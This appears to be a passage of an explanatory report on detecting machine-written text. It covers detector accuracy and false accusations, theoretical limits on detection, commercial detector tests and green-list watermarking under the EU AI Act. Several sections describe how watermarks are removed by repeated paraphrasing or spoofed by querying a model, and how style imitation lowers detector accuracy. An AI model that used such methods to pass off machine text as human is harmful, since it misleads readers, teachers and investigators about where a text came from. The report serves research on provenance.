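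Macko and Anantha Ramakrishnan warn of false accusations. The danger is greater when people treat machine origin as evidence of disinformation, because they may then suspect a writer whom a detector has wrongly flagged of deceiving the public as well as using AI.

### How Macko and KInIT say detectors should be used

In the paper on his competition-winning system, Macko writes that automated detection can help people identify machine text, and that robustness on unfamiliar text is still a challenge. KInIT calls detection an auxiliary indicator that can help, for example, in finding disinformation.

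KInIT has taken a similar position in public. Its *V2.1 Správa o výsledkoch komunikácie, diseminácie a exploitácie* (2026) lists the RobIndAI project's talks and meetings, including a webinar for media professionals, a podcast on disinformation and a meeting with European Commission officials. In discussions with experts, the project presented detection as one of several indicators of credibility. When KInIT announced CEAID on LinkedIn in February 2026, it wrote that people like to think detection is solved until "the real world proves otherwise". Journalists can see the approach in *veraAI Tutorial 4* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union video demonstrating a plug-in that assesses whether a text is likely to manipulate readers as well as whether it appears machine-generated.

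KInIT limits its published RobIndAI detectors to non-commercial research, and users have to request access. But the project's intended audiences also include the police, and a wrong verdict could have serious consequences in police work. At a precision of about 50%, a flag on a single post would not justify even an informal accusation.

Detectors are better suited to examining many posts together. The Ján Kuciak Investigative Centre, a Slovak organisation of investigative journalists, consulted KInIT about how reliably detectors could help it analyse fake accounts and coordinated behaviour in Slovak. Suppose an account has published 50 posts and the error rates from *Beyond Speculation* apply. The detector would flag an average of about 25 posts if a model wrote them all, but only about 0.5 if people did. Many flags would therefore be strong evidence of machine writing.

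Repeated flags on an account are weaker evidence if the detector's errors are not independent. A detector that misclassifies one person's writing will probably do so again in the next post, so a few innocent users may collect many flags. An account that does use a language model may still belong to an ordinary person. To show coordination, investigators would need other evidence, such as accounts that post the same claims at the same times.

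### Does machine-written disinformation matter?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. False stories were already plentiful, and in their view the main limits on their influence are how many people want them and how many they reach. Making such stories easier to write does little to change either.

The same argument applies to personalised disinformation. Zugecova and colleagues acknowledge that a tailored message still needs a way to reach its audience, such as an influential account, and that earlier work found such targeting had only limited persuasive effects. They say they measured only the potential for harm. Their conclusion that the fear of misuse is justified therefore concerns what models will write, and their study provides no evidence on whether anyone would believe it.

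Jason Lucas, a co-author of *Beyond Speculation*, and other colleagues replied that this view overlooks the "long tail" of unusual situations in which disinformation does the most damage, such as sudden crises and places with few resources to counter false claims. A small amount of machine text could matter there even if it makes little difference overall.

*Beyond Speculation* fits parts of both arguments. If about 2% of fact-checked posts were machine-written in 2023, language models had not flooded this part of social media by then, though a figure that old is a poor guide to late 2026. An average also cannot rule out serious harm in particular places. Detectors are often least reliable in the smaller languages where, according to the long-tail argument, some of the greatest risks lie. A low share of flagged posts in such a language would therefore be little reassurance, and a high share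 might consist mostly of false positives.

Macko returned to the question in *False Alarm or Real Threat?*, a book chapter with Papadopoulou, Teyssou and colleagues (2026) that also covers deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). They consider AI-generated content a serious challenge to public trust but acknowledge that the technology can do good.

Proving that a recording is fake does not show how many votes it changed, as Slovakia's 2023 election illustrates. A deepfake that supposedly revealed election fraud appeared before a pro-Russian candidate won, and some people called the election the first to be swung by deepfakes. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, questions that account and points to other factors that had made Slovak voters especially susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation.

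To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare how far machine-written and human-written falsehoods spread, and how many people believe them. Detectors could help sort the posts, but at a precision of about 50%, half the posts in the "machine-written" group would be by people, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

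## Watermarking and the dispute over whether detection is possible

A more accurate detector would make that comparison easier, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how accurate a detector can be. Some argue mathematically that detection will get harder as language models improve. Others point to commercial detectors that already make very few mistakes on English text. Watermarking avoids part of the problem because the model's operator adds a signal to the machine text that a test can look for.

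### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on the AUC of any detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest gap, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 if people and the model write exactly alike, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

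The proof is short. The texts that a detector flags form a set. A machine text falls in it with a probability equal to the true positive rate, and a human text with a probability equal to the false positive rate. These probabilities can't differ by more than TV, so:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The area under the highest ROC curve that this rule allows gives the limit on AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

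If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector could catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as language models improve, citing two experiments. In the first, they trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, and TV between the networks' output and the data they imitated was smaller for larger networks. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with human web text, replacing every token with one of only five symbols to make the calculation manageable. TV again fell as the models grew.

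This is weak evidence about current models. Reducing a vocabulary to five symbols discards most of what a detector would use. Companies now also train their models to give helpful answers, which can move a model's style away from ordinary human writing even as its quality improves.

The inequality also lets us estimate a minimum for TV from a detector's results. If a detector catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, TV must be at least about 0.89 for texts of that kind. Good test results are therefore evidence that the limit does not yet matter much for those texts.

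### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but reject the pessimistic conclusion. They argue that an investigator often has more than one text from the same source. If human and machine writing differ at all, the TV between whole collections of texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed for a given AUC rises roughly with 1/TV², so halving the TV means collecting about four times as many.

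Suppose a detector flags 60% of machine posts and 40% of human ones, which is the best it can do when TV is 0.2. Its result for a single post is nearly useless. But an investigator with 100 posts from one account could call the account automated if the detector flags more than 50 of them. If the errors are independent, this rule catches about 97% of machine-written accounts and wrongly flags about 2% of human ones.

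Longer texts are easier to classify because they contain more sentences to judge. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier had an AUC of 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer texts. The experiments used generators ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2, so the exact figures are out of date.

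The reply is little help for a single short post, since there is no more text to collect. It applies much better to an account with hundreds of posts, with some caveats. Chakraborty and colleagues show that related posts carry less information, so an investigator needs more of them. Their ideal detector also uses the exact probability of each text as human writing and as machine writing, which no real detector has. A real detector tends to repeat its mistakes on the same person's posts. The theorem also assumes that all the posts come from a single source, but many accounts probably mix human and machine posts.

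### Tests of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open one, a RoBERTa model trained on GPT-2's output. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a matching set. The table gives the error rates at a threshold of 0.5. For machine texts that the detectors missed, it shows the range across the four models.

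| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa (open) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Jabarian and Imas also report results at thresholds they chose separately for each kind of writing. Pangram then missed at most 2% of machine texts in any category, but wrongly flagged up to 0.75% of human ones. These results make all the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because the thresholds were chosen using the test texts themselves. But Pangram's results at a threshold of 0.5 already imply a TV of about 0.97 or more for these passages, far above the 0.2 in the pessimistic example.

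Epoch AI, a research institute, got similar results with the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026 and with newer generators: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages of about 500 words, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. When the models wrote from a basic prompt, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. (Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a false positive rate of around 0.6%, which would be a lot of students at a large university.)

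The detectors did worse when Epoch AI gave the models five passages by an author and asked them to imitate the style. Pangram missed 10% of the machine passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, each missed about a quarter or more. These results fit Sadasivan and colleagues' argument better than those for basic prompts, since a model imitating a particular writer should produce text closer to human writing. However, the best detectors still caught about 90% of the machine passages overall.

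Seth Layton, Patrick Traynor and colleagues reached a far more negative conclusion in *AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), they took about 6,000 papers submitted to security conferences before ChatGPT, had language models write a counterpart to each, and ran five popular commercial detectors on both sets. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two of the detectors did well at first but became much less reliable after a trivial change to the language models' instructions. The researchers call such tools "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

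These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. All three found that some commercial detectors are very accurate on plain machine text. The three detectors Epoch AI tested all did well on it, while the other two studies included some that did badly. All three also found that at least some detectors miss much more when somebody tries to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas ran their machine texts through a commercial rewriting tool, after which GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. How well detection works depends a good deal on which detector an institution buys and whether the writers it checks are trying to avoid detection.

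### Who gets wrongly flagged

An average false positive rate can hide much higher rates for particular groups. In the best-known example, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in 2023 on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. According to *Who Wrote This?* (2026), the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and all seven flagged the same 18. When the researchers had an AI system revise the essays, the writing looked more human to the detectors and the average fell to 11.6%.

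*Who Wrote This?* cautions that these figures may not apply to current detectors, but the underlying problem remains. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares the scores 13 detectors gave 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing lowered the scores from some detectors and raised those from others. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13.

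Results also depend on which labels count as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly machine. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both had low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted. A teacher who treats "mixed" as proof of cheating will therefore get a much higher false positive rate than the headline figures.

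### Experienced human readers

Some people also rival detection software. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer found in 2025 that people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing are good at recognising machine text. The majority vote of five such users was wrong about only one of 300 English articles. Most readers lack that experience, which probably explains why readers in earlier experiments did only slightly better than guessing.

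Jabarian and Imas don't consider human readers a substitute for software, because five experienced readers could check a disputed article or a suspicious essay but not millions of social-media posts.

### Why Macko's results look worse

Macko's detectors made far more mistakes on unfamiliar text than the best commercial ones did in these tests. This is partly because his group mostly tests models that researchers can download and train. The one open detector in Jabarian and Imas's study also did terribly.

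Studies on both sides of the dispute tested GPTZero. It caught 6% of machine texts in MULTITuDE but at least 97% in Jabarian and Imas's study, where it also had a lower false positive rate. The company had two years to improve it, but the texts also changed from news in 11 languages to passages that appear to be entirely in English, so it is unclear from the two figures how much of the gain came from a better detector.

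Language may well account for much of the remaining gap. Commercial firms have the most data and the most customers in English, and neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested smaller languages. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports the company's own false positive rates of 0.016% on English Wikipedia and 0.08% on Arabic Wikipedia. Both are very low, but the Arabic rate is five times as high. These rates also don't measure how much machine text the detector catches in Arabic.

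Jabarian and Imas also used fewer generators, four mainstream models, while MIX, the collection on which Macko's detectors struggled most, has texts from 75. Length probably matters less than one might expect, at least for the best detector. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's AUC was at least 0.96 for every combination of genre and generator, while GPTZero's fell as low as 0.78. The samples were small, with only 160 human passages.

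The commercial results are good evidence that detection is still possible, and they make Macko's scores a poor guide to what the best product can do in English. They are much weaker evidence against his findings about other languages and unusual generators. Settling that question would require running the leading commercial detectors on collections such as MultiSocial and MIX.

### How a watermark works

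John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known text watermark in 2023. It changes how a language model chooses each token:

1. The model gives a score to every token that could come next.
2. A program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list", which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a "red list" with the rest. The same previous token always produces the same split.
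4. The program raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, and the model then picks a token in the usual way.

The model now tends to choose a green word when several words would fit, but when only one makes sense, it usually picks that word whatever its colour. Readers don't notice the pattern, because the lists change with every token.

Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, without running the language model. Suppose a text has T tokens, of which g are green. A person who knows nothing about the lists should hit a green token with probability γ, so the test measures how far g exceeds the expected number:

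z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With 130 green tokens out of 200 and γ = 0.5, chance would give about 100, and the denominator is √50 ≈ 7.07. So z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2, and about one human text in 90,000 would score that high. The next table keeps the green share at 65% and changes only the length.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance for a human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | about 1 in 35 |
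| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | about 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion |

These odds use the normal approximation, which is rough for the shortest text, and assume that each token is an independent trial. A repeated phrase breaks that assumption because its tokens have the same colours every time, so a careful test counts repeats only once.

This is a big advantage over a detector, whose false positive rate researchers must estimate from human texts that may not resemble the texts it is later used on. In the earlier example with 9,800 human-written posts, the detector wrongly flagged about 106. If the posts were 200 tokens long, a watermark test with a false positive rate of 1 in 90,000 would wrongly flag about 0.1 on average.

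Watermarking also fits the theory. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a watermark can make TV large even if the model otherwise writes just like a person, so the upper limit on AUC can be close to 1.

### What watermarks can and cannot replace

Macko's benchmarks cover detectors, so the comparison with watermarks relies on other people's work. The most important difference is that a detector needs no cooperation from the company behind the model, whereas a watermark exists only if that company adds it. Outsiders can then test for the watermark only if the company provides a key or a testing service. Sadasivan and colleagues note that watermarking would have to cover all the major models to prevent misuse, since a propagandist could otherwise switch to one without it.

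Watermarking is very hard to enforce on models with open weights. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computer, where they control how it picks tokens and so can leave out the watermarking step. Detectors at least have a chance of identifying text from these models without a watermark.

Watermarks work better across languages. The test compares a text's green share with what chance would produce, rather than comparing the text with examples of human writing, so it needs no Slovak or Kazakh training data and is no more likely to flag someone writing in a second language. Both methods are weak on short texts. A 40-token post with a 65% green share gives only weak evidence, and a short factual answer may leave the model so little choice of words that the green share hardly rises.

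Rewriting can remove a watermark because it replaces the tokens that carry the pattern. Sadasivan and colleagues used another language model to repeatedly paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of passages the watermark test detected fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters gave 70% of the paraphrases high marks for keeping the original content. With a detector from OpenAI, paraphrasing lowered the detection rate from 100% to 60%.

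A longer text can make up for some of the loss. If rewriting cuts the green share from 65% to 55%, a 200-token text has a z of only 1.4, but a 2,000-token text has a z of 4.5. A watermark is therefore more likely to survive light editing of a long article than a thorough rewrite of a short post.

False accusations also remain possible. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker can query a watermarked model many times, work out which tokens it favours, and then write text that tests positive. The odds in the table don't cover this case, because they apply only to writers who don't know the lists. A more ordinary problem, which Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, is that a person's own writing can pick up a model's mark when they ask the model to edit it. The mark is evidence that a model produced the wording, but not that it produced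 the ideas.

### The EU's marking duty

Until 2026, this comparison was mostly theoretical for the leading chatbots. Since August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required generative AI providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, though older models have a transition period. The requirement applies where marking is technically feasible, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*.

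Anthropic has signed the code of practice that accompanies the duty. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to watermarking text from all Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. The marks apply worldwide, including to text that other businesses generate through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic is also working on marks for its older models. Its watermark is a secret statistical pattern in word choices, the same general idea as a green list. Kanchwala reports that it survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages. Anthropic has promised to help outsiders detect the marks but had not published tools for this by 11 August.

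OpenAI has taken a narrower approach, announcing its plans on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that the watermark will cover text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU. Businesses using OpenAI's programming interface can choose whether to add it. OpenAI's own tests show that editing can weaken the watermark, and the company is giving researchers access to detection first.

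Someone running a disinformation campaign can easily avoid OpenAI's watermark by working outside the EU or not opting in, and can avoid both companies' marks by using an open model. The marks will mostly identify text from people who weren't trying to hide anything. That is still useful to a publisher or teacher who wants to know where a text came from, provided they don't treat a missing mark as proof that a human wrote the text.

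Watermarks could also help researchers such as Macko's group measure how well detectors work on real posts, where they rarely know whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Posts that carry a company's watermark would be a sample of known machine text, and the share that a detector catches would estimate its true positive rate. That estimate would probably be too high, because the sample would be mostly lightly edited text from a few well-known models.
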